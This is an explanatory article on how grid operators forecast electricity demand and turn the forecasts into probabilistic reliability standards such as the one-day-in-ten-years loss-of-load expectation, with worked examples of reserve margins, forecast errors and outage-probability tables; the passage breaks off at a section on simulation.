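# Electricity demand forecasts and grid reliability standards as probabilistic safety guarantees

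## What does a grid operator promise when it plans for enough power?

An electric grid is a network of power plants and wires that delivers electricity to homes and businesses at the moment they use it. A grid operator runs the high-voltage part of the network and decides, minute by minute, which plants produce and how much. Because power plants take years to build, operators also have to forecast demand years ahead and see that there will be enough supply to meet it. In much of North America, planners aim for enough supply that shortages should force them to cut off customers on no more than one day in ten years. This target serves as a probabilistic safety guarantee for millions of people, based on a demand forecast and estimates of how often plants break down.

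A grid's load is the demand on it at a given moment, measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). The highest load in a period is the peak load. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid serving most of Texas. Its record peak before summer 2026 was 85.5 GW, set on 10 August 2023. ERCOT expected a peak above 92.2 GW in summer 2026, according to CultureMap Dallas' *ERCOT braces for record-breaking power demand across Texas this summer* (2026).

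### Balance, frequency and load shed

Wires don't store electricity. Batteries and reservoirs can store some energy in other forms, but the power flowing into a grid must still match the power flowing out at every instant. Operators can detect a mismatch from the grid's frequency, the number of cycles its alternating current completes each second, which is normally 60 in North America and 50 in most of the rest of the world. The large generators on a grid spin in step, so the whole grid shares one frequency. When load exceeds the power that the turbines supply, the generators make up the difference from their own rotational energy, so they slow down and the frequency falls. When supply exceeds load, they speed up and the frequency rises.

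Small changes in frequency are routine. When frequency dips, control systems at power plants automatically raise output within seconds. Texas RE, which oversees reliability on ERCOT's grid, has a draft standard for this response, *Primary Frequency Response in the ERCOT Region*. It assigns duties to the grid operator and to the companies that own and run generators, with the aim of keeping frequency "within defined limits".

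A large fall in frequency can set off a chain of plant disconnections. Running well below design speed can damage turbines, so protective devices disconnect them from the grid. Each disconnection widens the gap between supply and load, which makes the frequency fall faster and more plants disconnect. A shortage that began as a few per cent of load can black out the entire grid within minutes. Recovery is slow because most power stations need outside electricity to start, so a few "black start" units that can start alone have to bring up the rest in stages.

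Operators avoid this by deliberately cutting off some customers, which the industry calls load shed. *Metrics Explainers*, from the research institute EPRI, describes how a shortage usually unfolds over many minutes or even hours. Operators see the scarcity coming and ask the public to save power. Plants keep up with rising demand for a while. Then operators must choose between running "lean", which means using the spare capacity they hold against sudden breakdowns, and shedding load to keep that reserve. They can also lower the voltage a little. If demand keeps climbing, they disconnect customers in steps. Running lean avoids disconnecting customers for the moment, but with the reserve gone, the failure of a single plant can put the whole grid at risk.

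Texas likewise counts a shortage before capacity runs out. Under the Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Reliability Standard for the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) Region*, a loss-of-load event occurs when operators shed load because available capacity cannot cover both the load and a minimum operating reserve. Some Texans would therefore lose power while the grid still had generating capacity available. To share the burden, operators rotate the outages, reconnecting one group of neighbourhoods as they disconnect the next. For 2026, ERCOT (2026) proposed 13,988 MW as the most load that operators could safely rotate, about a sixth of the 2023 record peak.

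### Which outages the standard counts

A grid can have enough power plants and still fail. The New York State Reliability Council (NYSRC), the non-profit that writes the reliability rules for New York's grid, distinguishes adequacy from security in its *Reliability Rules & Compliance Manual* (2026). Adequacy is the ability to supply customers' total demand at all times, allowing for planned outages and reasonably expected unplanned ones. Security is the ability to withstand sudden disturbances, such as a short circuit or the unexpected loss of a line. The blackout of August 2003, which cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, was a failure of security. The region had enough power plants that day, but the blackout spread from the loss of several lines in Ohio.

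Engineers plan for security by simulating the loss of particular lines and plants and checking that the rest of the grid keeps running. The one-day-in-ten-years standard covers only resource adequacy, which means having enough resources to meet load. These resources include generation, imports from neighbouring grids, and customers who accept payment to use less when supply is tight.

Neither kind of planning covers a tree that brings down the wires on one street. NYSRC accepts the loss of "small or radial portions" of the system, radial meaning a pocket that hangs on a single line, as long as the rest keeps performing. The federal reliability statute, in *Title 16—Conservation* of the U.S. Code, also excludes local distribution facilities from the "bulk-power system" it covers. Most household power cuts start on those local wires, so a town can lose power every winter even if its grid fully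 meets the standard.

### Who plans, and how far ahead

Planning for adequacy runs on three time scales, and the remedies available shrink as the date approaches.

Planners assess the grid years ahead, while there is still time to build plants. Every two years, the New York Independent System Operator (NYISO), which runs the state's grid, must assess the next ten years. If any year falls short of the standard, it calculates how many more megawatts that year would need to meet it. ERCOT must assess the current year and the system it expects three years later. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) oversees the individual operators. It writes and enforces reliability standards and publishes its own ten-year outlook. In the 2025 edition, NERC found adequacy risks in 13 of its 23 assessment areas (Henry, *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment*).

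For the coming season, the set of power plants is nearly fixed. Operators can schedule maintenance outside the riskiest weeks and arrange imports, and governments can stop plants from closing. The US Department of Energy had used emergency powers to keep plants open more than 40 times since May 2025, according to National Law Review's *The Power Grid Passed Its Report Card. But Read the Fine Print* (2026). The same article reports that NERC's outlook for summer 2026 showed enough resources in every area for a normal peak and elevated risk in three regions, down from six a year earlier. In its seasonal outlook, ERCOT estimated the chance of a grid emergency at 0.09% in June and 0.21% in July.

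The grid operator alone plans for the coming day. Its staff forecast load hour by hour, decide which plants to start, and hold some capacity back as operating reserve. A mistake can cause a shortage even on a grid with ample plants, if too few of them are running to meet the load. The one-day-in-ten-years standard applies to planning done years ahead, not to these daily decisions.

### From a margin to a promise

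Planners express "enough" as a reserve margin, the capacity above the expected peak load as a percentage of that peak. New York's rules put it in one line:

required capacity = (1 + reserve margin ÷ 100) × forecast peak load

NYSRC (2025), in a filing to the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), adopted a margin of 24.5% for the year beginning 1 May 2026. With an illustrative forecast peak of 30 GW, the state would need 37.35 GW of capacity, and each gigawatt of error in the forecast would shift the requirement by about 1.25 GW.

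Much of Long Island's margin of nearly 25% in generating capacity makes up for units that will be out of order. Planners discount each unit by its record of forced outages, which are unplanned losses of a generating unit. The Long Island Power Authority's *Statement Of Long Island Choice (LIC) Parameters* (2026) requires each electricity seller to hold installed capacity equal to 124.5% of its customers' load (with an allowance for line losses), or 106.11% after the discount. The ratio implies that planners count on about 85% of the installed capacity. The remaining margin, about 6% of load, has to cover hotter weather than forecast and more plant outages than usual.

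Planners size the margin to meet the one-day-in-ten-years standard, which requires enough supply that shortages force the grid operator to cut off customers on no more than one day in ten years, on average. Engineers write this as a loss-of-load expectation (LOLE) of 0.1 days per year. Planners run a probabilistic model of load and supply, count the days on which supply falls short, and adjust the margin until the average is 0.1 days per year.

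The standard of one shortage day in ten years is an average, so it does not guarantee that a given decade will have at most one. Tindemans, Stephen and Figueroa Acevedo (2021), in a presentation to a NERC forum, illustrate this with a weather bureau that has recorded ten days of rain in a hundred years. The average is one day in ten years, yet the decade from 1884 to 1893 had two. If shortage days on a grid exactly at the standard occurred independently of one another, a decade would have about a 37% chance of having none, and roughly one decade in four would have two or more. Real shortage days tend to cluster because a cold spell or heat wave lasts several days, so one should expect more decades with none and some that are much worse.

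The average also doesn't measure how severe a shortage is. A day with one hour of shortage counts the same as a day with twenty. In the paper behind the presentation, Stephen, Tindemans and colleagues (2021) warn against reading the standard as 24 hours of shortage in ten years, because a grid planned that way could fall short on 24 days. In NYSRC's draft *2026-2027 IRM Study* (2025), a plan that met the standard had an expected 0.361 hours of shortage a year, or about three and a half hours for each shortage day. The Texas commission also requires that at most 1% of simulations contain a shortage longer than 12 hours, and at most 1% a shortage too large for operators to manage safely with rotating outages.

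### Where the promise binds

NERC's continent-wide standards do not address planning for resource adequacy, according to ReliabilityFirst's *RF Regional Standard BAL-502-RF-03 up for five-year review* (2023). ReliabilityFirst, NERC's regional body for parts of the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest, has a standard for its own territory. FERC approved the first version in *Planning Resource Adequacy Assessment Reliability Standard* (2011). The two planning organisations there must analyse their systems every year against a criterion of one day in ten years, document the results and identify any gap, but the main requirements do not oblige them to close it.

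New York has a binding rule. NYSRC calculates the statewide margin each year from the 0.1-day criterion, and FERC must approve any change to it. NYISO then divides the requirement among the companies that sell electricity to customers, and each must buy its share. The Long Island figure of 124.5% is one such share. The cables to the island can carry only a limited amount of power, so capacity equal to 110.3% of a seller's load must count as local to Long Island.

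In Texas the same number is a planning target, although it is in the state's administrative code. If ERCOT's assessment finds that the grid does not meet the target, ERCOT must explain why and give the commission a list of possible electricity market changes and their costs. The commission then decides whether any change is necessary, and the rule does not require anyone to build or buy capacity. The first assessment was due to take all of 2026, according to ERCOT's *Trending Topic Reliability Standard* (2026).

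### A guarantee relative to a model

Under the Texas rule, the grid meets the standard if "an ERCOT probability-based model simulation demonstrates" that it does. New York's criterion is less explicit, but New York also uses a simulation to determine compliance. So the operator promises that, if load and supply behave as the model describes, the expected number of shortage days will be at most 0.1 a year. If the model is flawed, so is the guarantee, and the flaw won't be visible in the published figure.

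NYSRC's filing shows how much the required margin depends on modeling assumptions. It lists 28 changes to the model and its inputs since the previous year's study. Sixteen of them raised the required margin by a total of 6.27 percentage points, and twelve lowered it by 4.66. The largest increase, 1.37 points, came from modeling limits on winter fuel supplies. On the illustrative 30 GW peak, that adds about 410 MW to the requirement, the capacity of a fair-sized power plant. Even a new version of the simulation software changed the margin by 0.05 points.

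The final base case put the margin needed to meet the standard at 25.6%, but NYSRC's executive committee used its judgement and adopted 24.5%. It cited sensitivity studies with results above and below the base case, as well as planned changes to how NYISO sets local requirements. That may well be sensible, since no single model run is completely reliable. If the base case is right, though, New York should expect slightly more than 0.1 shortage days a year at that margin.

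In Texas, people disagreed about the assumptions before the model had run. ERCOT asked for comments on which power plants to count in 2029. Ten commenters wanted more capacity in the model, and many of them proposed including every project supported by a state loan programme or more of the projects waiting to connect. One commenter wanted to assume that planned projects would arrive a year late. Each choice would change the model's estimate of shortage risk for 2029 without changing the grid itself. Demand assumptions are also unsettled. In August 2026, Texas officials said that a pause on connecting new data centres could affect ERCOT's long-term load forecast and the reliability assessment (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*).

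## Why is total electricity demand predictable, and how is it forecast?

Grid operators usually forecast the electricity load of a whole state a day ahead to within a few per cent, even though a single household's use is hard to predict from one hour to the next. Turning on an oven or a clothes dryer can triple a house's load. Adding up millions of customers removes most of this randomness, and the variation that remains has a few causes that forecasters can measure.

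### What averages out and what doesn't

Suppose each home uses 1 kW on average in a given hour, with a standard deviation (the typical size of a deviation from the average) of 1 kW. If the homes vary independently, their deviations partly cancel. The total for N homes then averages N kW with a standard deviation of only √N kW, so the variation relative to the total falls as 1/√N.

Now suppose that something also moves every home in the same direction, such as a hot afternoon, with a standard deviation of 5%. These deviations can't cancel. The relative variation of the total becomes

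relative variation = √(1/N + 0.05²)

| Homes | Independent part | Shared part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5% | 100.1% |
| 100 | 10% | 5% | 11.2% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 5% | 5.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 5% | 5.0% |

Beyond about ten thousand homes, adding customers makes total demand almost no more predictable. The remaining variation is shared across customers and comes mostly from temperature, the hour, the day of the week, holidays and the state of the economy. Forecasting a grid's load mainly means modelling these drivers.

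Sevlian and Rajagopal (2014), in *Short Term Electricity Load Forecasting on Varying Levels of Aggregation*, measured the effect with a year of meter readings from more than 180,000 Californian customers. They drew random groups of homes, from a single home up to 100,000 and more, and forecast each group's load. For forecasts a full day ahead, the errors followed a curve of the same form as the formula above:

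error (%) = √(3562/W + 41.9)

Here W is the group's average load in kilowatts, and the error is the root-mean-square error as a percentage of that load. The formula gives an error of about 60% for a load of 1 kW, 8.8% for 100 kW and 6.7% for 1,000 kW. The error never falls below 6.5%, however large the group.

Sevlian and Rajagopal call this floor the irreducible error, but it depends on the model. For day-ahead forecasts, they applied a generic method to thousands of random groups without tuning it, and they note that tuned methods do much better. For forecasts one hour ahead, the floor was 2.1% with their simplest model and 1.2% with one that used more hours of past load. The second model used only past load, and its floor rose to 10.9% at four hours ahead. The day-ahead method did better over a full day, probably because it also used temperature.

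For small groups, all the one-hour-ahead methods had similar errors, and the paper concludes that most elaborate methods for small loads are fitting random noise.

The averaging also requires that no single customer make up a large part of the total. If one customer accounts for a tenth of the load, its decisions noticeably change the total, which is one reason a few huge data centres are harder to forecast than a city with the same load.

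### Temperature and the calendar

On most grids, the relation between temperature and load is roughly U-shaped. Load is lowest on mild days, when people need neither heating nor cooling. It rises on hot days because air conditioners work harder, and on cold days to the extent that people heat with electricity. In New England, where most homes burn gas or oil for heat, the record summer peak is 28,130 MW and the record winter peak is 22,818 MW, according to ISO New England (2026), which runs the region's grid.

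A simple regression can capture this. The following equation gives the load in gigawatts at 6 p.m. on an imaginary grid about the size of New England's:

load = 12 + 0.45 × max(0, T − 18) + 0.10 × max(0, 15 − T) − 0.8 × weekend + 0.5 × yesterday's error

T is the temperature in degrees Celsius, and "weekend" is 1 on Saturdays and Sundays and 0 otherwise. "Yesterday's error" is yesterday's load at 6 p.m. minus the value that the other terms gave for it. The two "max" terms are the arms of the U, and both are zero between 15 and 18 degrees. On a weekday, the equation gives 12 GW at 17 degrees and 18.75 GW at 33 degrees. If yesterday's error was 0.4 GW, today's forecast rises by 0.2 GW. Forecasters choose the coefficients by fitting the equation to several years of data.

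In this equation, the effect of a temperature forecast error depends on the temperature. If the temperature forecast is one degree too low at 33 degrees, the load forecast is 0.45 GW, or 2.4%, too low. The same error at 17 degrees has no effect. Weather errors therefore cause the largest load forecast errors on very hot and very cold days, when supply is most likely to be tight.

Roberts (2026), in *Prototype Methodology for 7-Day Probabilistic Load Forecast*, notes that temperature forecasts for New England tend to be too low in high heat and too high in severe cold. Both errors make the load forecast too low on the days when load is highest.

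Rooftop solar has added another shared driver. Panels on homes and businesses reduce the power their owners draw from the grid, so grid operators see only the remaining demand. New England has more than 8,000 MW of these panels, according to ISO New England's *New England power system prepared for summer heat* (2026). They cut the expected summer peak by more than 1,700 MW and have moved it from mid-afternoon to between 5 and 6 p.m. On 2 June 2026, the region's load reached its lowest point of the month in the hour before noon, when load used to be well above its overnight low. A bank of cloud affects many panels at once, so the operator now needs a good forecast of sunshine as well as temperature.

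### Forecasting tomorrow

A day-ahead forecast begins with the weather. ISO New England uses forecasts of temperature, humidity, wind, cloud and sunshine for 23 cities. Forecasters add the hour, the day of the week, the month and any holidays. They also add recent load, which reflects changes the other inputs miss, such as a factory closing for repairs.

A model then turns these inputs into a load for each hour. In Sevlian and Rajagopal's simple day-ahead method, one regression forecasts tomorrow's total consumption from recent days and temperature, another forecasts how that total will spread over the 24 hours, and the hourly forecast is the product of the two. Larger systems often use neural networks, which are flexible formulas with many weights that a computer fits to past data. Each model in Roberts' prototype for New England consists of 25 neural networks, one for the day's total and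 one for each hour. New York's operator, NYISO, forecasts load in each of the state's 11 zones with a combination of neural networks and regressions, as David Benatia describes in the IAEE Energy Forum (2020).

Companies have recently released foundation models for time series, such as Google's TimesFM and Amazon's Chronos. These models learn from large collections of data from many fields, so they can forecast a new series without being fitted to it. That could save a small utility a lot of work. On a large grid, though, most of the remaining error comes from factors that affect many customers at once, such as weather, and a foundation model, like a regression, needs a weather forecast to anticipate a cold front.

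Finally, staff check the model's output and revise it as the day goes on, though this doesn't always make it more accurate. On the morning of 11 June 2026, ISO New England expected a peak of 21,500 MW and a capacity surplus of just 65 MW, according to George (2026), in *System & Market Operations Report*. Before noon, several generators failed, and the operator raised its load forecast to 22,150 MW because the day was hotter and more humid than expected. It started two more generators and declared an alert. The load then peaked at 21,145 MW, so the morning forecast was 1.7% too high and the revised one 4.8% too high. With almost no surplus, forecasting too high was reasonable, because a forecast 4.8% too low could have left the region about 1,000 MW short of its requirement.

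### How accurate are day-ahead forecasts?

The usual measure is the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), the average size of the forecast errors as a percentage of actual load:

MAPE = (100/n) × Σ |actual − forecast| / actual

The sum runs over n hours. A forecast of 19.4 GW for an hour with a load of 20 GW has an error of 3%. Errors above and below the actual load count equally, so the MAPE doesn't show whether the forecasts tend to be too high or too low.

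NYISO's day-ahead forecasts had a mean error of 3% over 2013–2020, by Benatia's calculation. His own neural network had an error below 2%, even though it didn't use recent load. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because his network used the actual weather, whereas NYISO had to rely on weather forecasts, and because he tested it on hours drawn at random from the same years as its training data. Still, the gap suggests that errors in weather forecasts account for a fair part of NYISO's error.

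In *Improving Load Forecast in Energy Markets During COVID-19*, Wang and Wang (2021) forecast New York's load with three kinds of neural network and got similar errors, between 2.8% and 3.2% in normal times. The errors rose during the lockdowns of 2020. Sevlian and Rajagopal's survey of earlier studies found errors of roughly 1 to 3% for loads in the gigawatts, but most of those studies forecast only an hour or so ahead.

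An error of 3% on a load of 20 GW is 600 MW, about the output of a large power plant. Operators can cover that by keeping plants in reserve. But shortages happen in the worst hours, which an average error doesn't show. A forecast could have an excellent MAPE over a year and still be 10% too low on the coldest night.

Even the "actual" load is somewhat uncertain. On 12 June 2026, New England's peak was 22,258 MW by the control room's instruments and 22,772 MW by the more accurate meters used for billing, which also cover some small generators. The 2.3% difference is almost as large as a typical day-ahead error, so anyone comparing operators has to check that they are measuring the same thing.

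### Forecasting a range

To decide how much reserve to keep, an operator needs to know how far the load might stray from the forecast, and a single-number forecast doesn't include that information. Hong and Fan (2016), in *Probabilistic electric load forecasting*, write that researchers and the industry concentrated on single-number forecasts for more than a century. Interest in probabilistic forecasts grew in the decade before their review, as markets became more competitive and grids took on more wind and solar power.

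A probabilistic forecast usually consists of quantiles. The 90th percentile, or P90, is the load that the forecaster expects the actual load to stay below 90% of the time. A common way to score a quantile forecast is the pinball loss. If the forecast for quantile τ is q and the actual load is y, the loss is

- τ × (y − q) if the load is above the forecast
- (1 − τ) × (q − y) if the load is below it

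If a P90 forecast is 20 GW, the loss is 0.9 when the load is 21 GW and 0.1 when it is 19 GW. A forecast that is too low is penalized nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, which pushes the forecaster to aim high. The average loss is smallest when the load exceeds the forecast one time in ten, because at that point raising the forecast slightly would lower the average loss from low forecasts (0.9 × 10%) as much as it would raise the average loss from high ones (0.1 × 90%). A forecaster who wants the best score should therefore report an honest P90.

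The Global Energy Forecasting Competition of 2014 ranked its entries by pinball loss. It had separate tracks for load, prices, wind and solar power, and drew 581 participants from 61 countries, according to *Probabilistic energy forecasting* (2016).

Roberts' prototype shows how an operator might produce such a range today. One method uses errors in past weather forecasts to generate 150 versions of the coming week's weather, runs each through three load models, and summarizes the resulting 450 forecasts as five percentiles. Another adds the errors of past load forecasts on similar days to the current forecast. The prototype then blends the two methods' results hour by hour, giving more weight to whichever has the wider range.

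After about three months of daily runs, the results were close to what they should have been:

| Forecast percentile | Share of the time that load was below it |
|---|---|
| P10 | 11.1% |
| P25 | 24.6% |
| P50 | 48.5% |
| P75 | 76.7% |
| P90 | 90.8% |

This is encouraging, but a range can be right on average and wrong on particular kinds of day. Roberts reports that the winter forecasts ran too low. On days when the weather wasn't the main source of error, the weather-based method gave ranges too narrow to include the actual load. The other method assumes that errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and Roberts cautions that they may not. The assumption matters most for extreme errors, because a normal distribution can greatly underestimate how often they occur. Three months of forecasts also can't test for an event as rare as one shortage day in ten years.

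### Forecasting the peak years ahead

No one can forecast the weather on a particular day in 2033, so planners estimate how people would use electricity that year and then calculate the load under many kinds of weather.

Planners first separate the effect of weather from growth in past loads, so that they do not mistake a run of hot summers for rising demand. They call this weather normalisation. In the imaginary grid above, suppose last summer's peak fell on a 36-degree day and the hottest day of a typical summer reaches 33 degrees. Planners would subtract 3 × 0.45 = 1.35 GW from the recorded peak before comparing it with those of other years.

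ISO New England starts its forecast by fitting a model of ordinary load to nine or ten years of history (Rojo, 2025, *Overview of the Long-Term Load Forecast Methodology*). The model's inputs include about 25 weather variables and more than 40 calendar variables. Three trend variables, for heating, cooling and everything else, account for changes in factors such as the number of households, business activity, electricity prices and appliance efficiency. Separate forecasts cover electric vehicles, heat pumps and rooftop solar.

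For each future year, the planners run the model with the weather of 70 past years, adjusted for expected climate change. That gives 70 possible peaks for summer and 70 for winter. The middle value for each season is the "50/50" peak, which has an even chance of being too high or too low (American Public Power Association, 2026). The 90th percentile is the "90/10" peak, which the load should exceed in one year out of ten. Only seven of the 70 simulated peaks lie above it, so estimates of rarer peaks rest on very few cases. In Texas in February 2021, demand rose well above the extreme case planners had prepared for.

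ISO New England forecast a peak of 24,803 MW for summer 2025, according to the Franklin Observer's *Regional Demand for Electricity Expected to Rise Sharply*. The load reached about 26,000 MW that June, judging by the year-on-year change that George reports. A 50/50 forecast should be too low in half of all years, so this excess of about 5% doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. Checking whether the percentiles are right would take many years of peaks, and the planners will have changed the method long before then.

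The odds in "90/10" also reflect only uncertainty about the weather. All 70 simulations for a given year use the same assumptions about the economy and how many people will buy electric cars and heat pumps. They also use the same climate scenario, which planners picked from ten because its warming was moderate and fairly steady. If these assumptions are wrong, the real chance of exceeding the 90/10 peak could be much higher or lower than one in ten.

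These assumptions matter more the further ahead planners look. Rojo breaks down one simulated winter peak day in 2045, when the load before subtracting rooftop solar is 34,280 MW. Electric vehicles account for 5,070 MW of it and heat pumps for 10,190 MW, so about 45% of the peak comes from technologies that few people in the region use today. Past load is little help in predicting how fast people will adopt them, so planners have to rely on government policy, costs and judgement. Adoption is also a shared driver, because a generous subsidy or a cheap new heat pump would affect all six states at about the same time.

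### The record of long-range forecasts

Long-range forecasts have been much less accurate than day-ahead ones. *Load Forecasting in Electric Utility Integrated Resource Planning* (Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues, 2016) compared forecasts that 12 utilities in the western United States made between 2003 and 2007 with actual demand through 2014. All but one utility overestimated growth in electricity use, and eight of the eleven that forecast peak demand overestimated its growth. The table shows annual growth in energy use for six of the utilities, and the total forecast error as a share of the energy customers actually used.

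| Utility | Forecast growth | Actual growth | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portland General Electric | 2.6% | 0.2% | +19% |
| Nevada Power | 2.3% | 0.1% | +13% |
| Public Service Company of New Mexico | 2.2% | −1.4% | +7% |
| Los Angeles | 0.6% | 0.0% | +6% |
| PacifiCorp | 1.9% | 1.3% | +6% |
| NorthWestern | 0.6% | 1.2% | −2% |

Small errors in growth rates compound. If a utility forecasts that demand will grow 2.2% a year and demand stays flat, the forecast will be 24% too high after ten years.

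The main cause was the economy. The 2008 recession hit all the utilities, and most of them expected a quick recovery. They lowered their forecasts in later plans but still overestimated demand. A follow-up paper, *Long term load forecasting accuracy in electric utility integrated resource planning* (Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues, 2018), identifies overly optimistic assumptions about economic growth as a key reason for the errors. About three quarters of the utilities took their economic or population forecasts from outside sources, such as universities, government agencies and consulting firms. When forecasters share a view of the economy, their errors don't cancel, just as the effects of a heat wave don't average out over a million homes.

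More complicated models were only slightly more accurate. Utilities with a larger share of industrial customers tended to have larger forecast errors, which the 2016 study attributes to the difficulty of predicting when big customers will arrive or leave. None of the original plans contained enough information for an outsider to reproduce the forecast, so regulators and customers could not test how much the result depended on any particular assumption.

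Overestimating demand costs customers money if the utility builds plants it doesn't need, but it makes shortages less likely. In this sample, construction was only loosely linked to forecasts, and the utilities' purchases of new capacity did not closely follow changes in load.

Planners would be unwise to discount every long-range forecast. Since 2022, US forecasts have turned sharply upward, partly because of data centres. According to Grid Strategies' *Load Growth Forecast Reports*, the 2025 forecasts of utilities and grid operators projected 166 GW of national growth by 2030, six times the growth in the 2022 forecasts. If even half of that growth occurs, planners who relied on the 2022 forecasts, or lowered them to correct for past overestimates, will have planned for far too little demand.

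## How does a demand forecast become a loss-of-load expectation?

To judge whether a grid will run short, planners need a load forecast and an estimate of how much capacity is likely to be working when the load arrives. For each day of a future year, they calculate the probability that the available capacity will be less than the load. The sum of these probabilities is the loss-of-load expectation (LOLE).

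Engineers had discussed probabilistic methods since the 1930s, and Calabrese's *Generating Reserve Capacity Determined by the Probability Method* (1947) was one of the first worked-out versions of this calculation. Calabrese, an assistant engineer at the New York utility Consolidated Edison, counted the days on which the day's highest load would exceed the available capacity. For a small grid, this can be done by hand.

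### The outage table

The calculation starts with each unit's forced outage rate, the hours it was broken down divided by the hours it was either broken down or running. A unit that ran for 1,900 hours and was broken down for 100 has a rate of 5%. The figure is an estimate of a probability, not a rate, despite its name (Iowa State University, *Generation adequacy evaluation*, 2024). In the simplest model, a unit is either fully working or fully out.

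Planners then build a table of P(X), the probability that at least X megawatts are out across the whole grid. They add the units one at a time. For a unit with capacity c and forced outage rate q, the new table follows from the old one:

P_new(X) = (1 − q) × P_old(X) + q × P_old(X − c)

If the new unit works, which has probability 1 − q, the other units must account for all X megawatts of outages. If the new unit is out, the others must account for only X − c. P is 1 whenever X is zero or less, because outages can't total less than zero.

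Take a grid of 100 MW units, each with a 5% outage rate. With one unit, P(100) is 0.05. Adding a second gives

- P(100) = 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0975
- P(200) = 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

Repeating the step produces the rest of the table:

| Units | At least 100 MW out | At least 200 MW out | At least 300 MW out | At least 400 MW out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 9.75% | 0.25% | 0 | 0 |
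| 3 | 14.26% | 0.725% | 0.0125% | 0 |
| 4 | 18.55% | 1.402% | 0.0481% | 0.0006% |
| 5 | 22.62% | 2.259% | 0.1158% | 0.0030% |
| 6 | 26.49% | 3.277% | 0.2230% | 0.0086% |

The recursion saves a lot of computation. A grid with 32 units has more than four billion combinations of working and broken units, but *Evaluation Of Year 2020 IEEE RTS Generation Reliability Indices* (Preston, 2018) uses a table of only 2,652 numbers for such a grid, and 16,296 for the 380 generators of the ERCOT system.

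### Ten hot days and 355 ordinary ones

Suppose the load on this small grid peaks at 350 MW on ten hot days a year and at 250 MW on the other 355.

With five units, the grid has 500 MW. On a hot day it falls short if at least 200 MW are out, because that leaves 300 MW or less. The table gives a probability of 2.259%. On an ordinary day it falls short only if at least 300 MW are out, which has a probability of 0.1158%. So

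LOLE = 10 × 0.02259 + 355 × 0.001158 = 0.226 + 0.411 ≈ 0.64 days a year

That is more than six times the target of 0.1. With a sixth unit, a hot-day shortage takes 300 MW of outages and an ordinary-day shortage takes 400 MW:

LOLE = 10 × 0.002230 + 355 × 0.0000864 = 0.022 + 0.031 ≈ 0.053 days a year

Six units meet the target. The expected gap between shortage days grows from about 19 months to 19 years. Although a shortage is much less likely on an ordinary day than on a hot day, the 355 ordinary days account for more than half of the expected shortage days in both cases.

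The six units give a reserve margin of 71% over the 350 MW peak, far more than any large grid carries. The margin has to be this large because each unit's capacity is more than a quarter of the peak load. Forty-one 10 MW units with the same outage rate would lower the LOLE to about 0.04 with a margin of only 17%. Independent breakdowns average out over many units, just as households' random oven use averages out in the load. Having more units helps much less if one cause can disable many of them at once.

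### Days, hours and megawatt-hours

The LOLE is one of three common measures of a shortage. Write A for available capacity and L for load:

- LOLE = sum over days of Pr(A < L at some point in the day), in days per year
- LOLH = sum over hours of Pr(A < L in that hour), in hours per year
- EUE = sum over hours of the average of max(0, L − A), in megawatt-hours (MWh) per year

LOLH stands for loss-of-load hours and EUE for expected unserved energy. Unserved energy is the energy that customers want but do not get, and EUE averages it over all possible combinations of outages, including the many with no shortfall.

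In the example, suppose that each day's peak lasts three hours, that a broken unit stays broken throughout, and that the risk in other hours is small enough to ignore. With six units, the LOLH is then 3 × 0.053, or about 0.16 hours a year. On a hot day, three units out would leave the grid 50 MW short, four would leave it 150 MW short, and so on. Weighting these shortfalls by their probabilities gives an average of 0.120 MW on hot days and 0.0045 MW on ordinary ones. Hence

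EUE = 3 × (10 × 0.120 + 355 × 0.0045) ≈ 8.4 MWh a year

With five units, the LOLH is 1.9 hours and the EUE is 102 MWh.

*Beyond Expected Values* notes that only the EUE depends on the size of a shortfall. Preston took two versions of a test grid that members of IEEE, the electrical engineers' professional association, use to compare methods, and adjusted them until both had an LOLE of 0.1 days a year. One had 1,310 MW of wind and solar power and no uncertainty in the load forecast, and its EUE was 37 MWh a year. The other had about 5,200 MW of wind and solar and an uncertain forecast, and its EUE was 58 MWh a year. Both grids meet the one-day-in-ten-years standard, but customers of the second would lose over 50% more energy on average.

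### Why one day in ten years is not 2.4 hours a year

Some planners have converted 0.1 days a year into 2.4 hours a year, although the two standards aren't equivalent. *The Economics of Resource Adequacy Planning* (Carden, Wintermantel and Pfeifenberger, 2011) reports that the Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central United States, used the 2.4-hour version in its studies.

In their paper for the IEEE's working group on resource adequacy, Stephen and colleagues explain why an LOLE of 0.1 days a year does not generally mean 2.4 expected hours of shortage a year. Any day with a shortage counts as a full day in the LOLE, however brief the shortage, so planners cannot convert days into hours without knowing how long the shortages last. On a grid with 0.1 shortage days a year, the expected hours of shortage could be anywhere from 0.1, if every shortage lasted an hour, to 2.4, if every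 shortage lasted all day.

The five-unit grid has 0.64 shortage days a year, far above a limit of 0.1, but its 1.9 hours of shortage would pass a limit of 2.4 hours. Carden and colleagues studied a real system, generalised for publication, with about 40,000 MW of capacity and a normal peak of 36,000 MW. They found that a limit of 0.1 shortages a year required a reserve margin of 14.5%, while a limit of 2.4 hours required only 10%. The difference is about 1,600 MW, or several power plants.

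Stephen and colleagues trace the confusion partly to Calabrese, who loosely described his result as a "duration" and a "fraction of time". This did little harm while planners looked only at daily peaks, which don't show how long a shortage lasts, but it became a problem when they began to simulate every hour. Iowa State University's course notes still interpret an LOLE of 2.9 days as 2.9 complete days without enough power, assuming that each day's peak lasts all day.

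The working group does not object to a standard in hours, such as Great Britain's three hours a year. It only asks planners to state which period they count and not to present 2.4 hours a year as equivalent to the old standard.

A third version counts separate shortages instead of days. EPRI ranks this version, "one event in ten years", as the strictest of the three, which is true on a grid where two shortages can happen in a day. In California, for example, solar power reduces the midday load that other plants must serve, so shortages can occur both before and after midday. But if a cold spell leaves a grid short for four days without a break, that counts as one event and four days, so the limit on days is stricter.

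### Simulating thousands of years

The outage table treats each day or hour separately. That doesn't work for a battery, whose charge at 7 p.m. depends on how it was used at 5 p.m. The simple version of the table also assumes that units fail independently.

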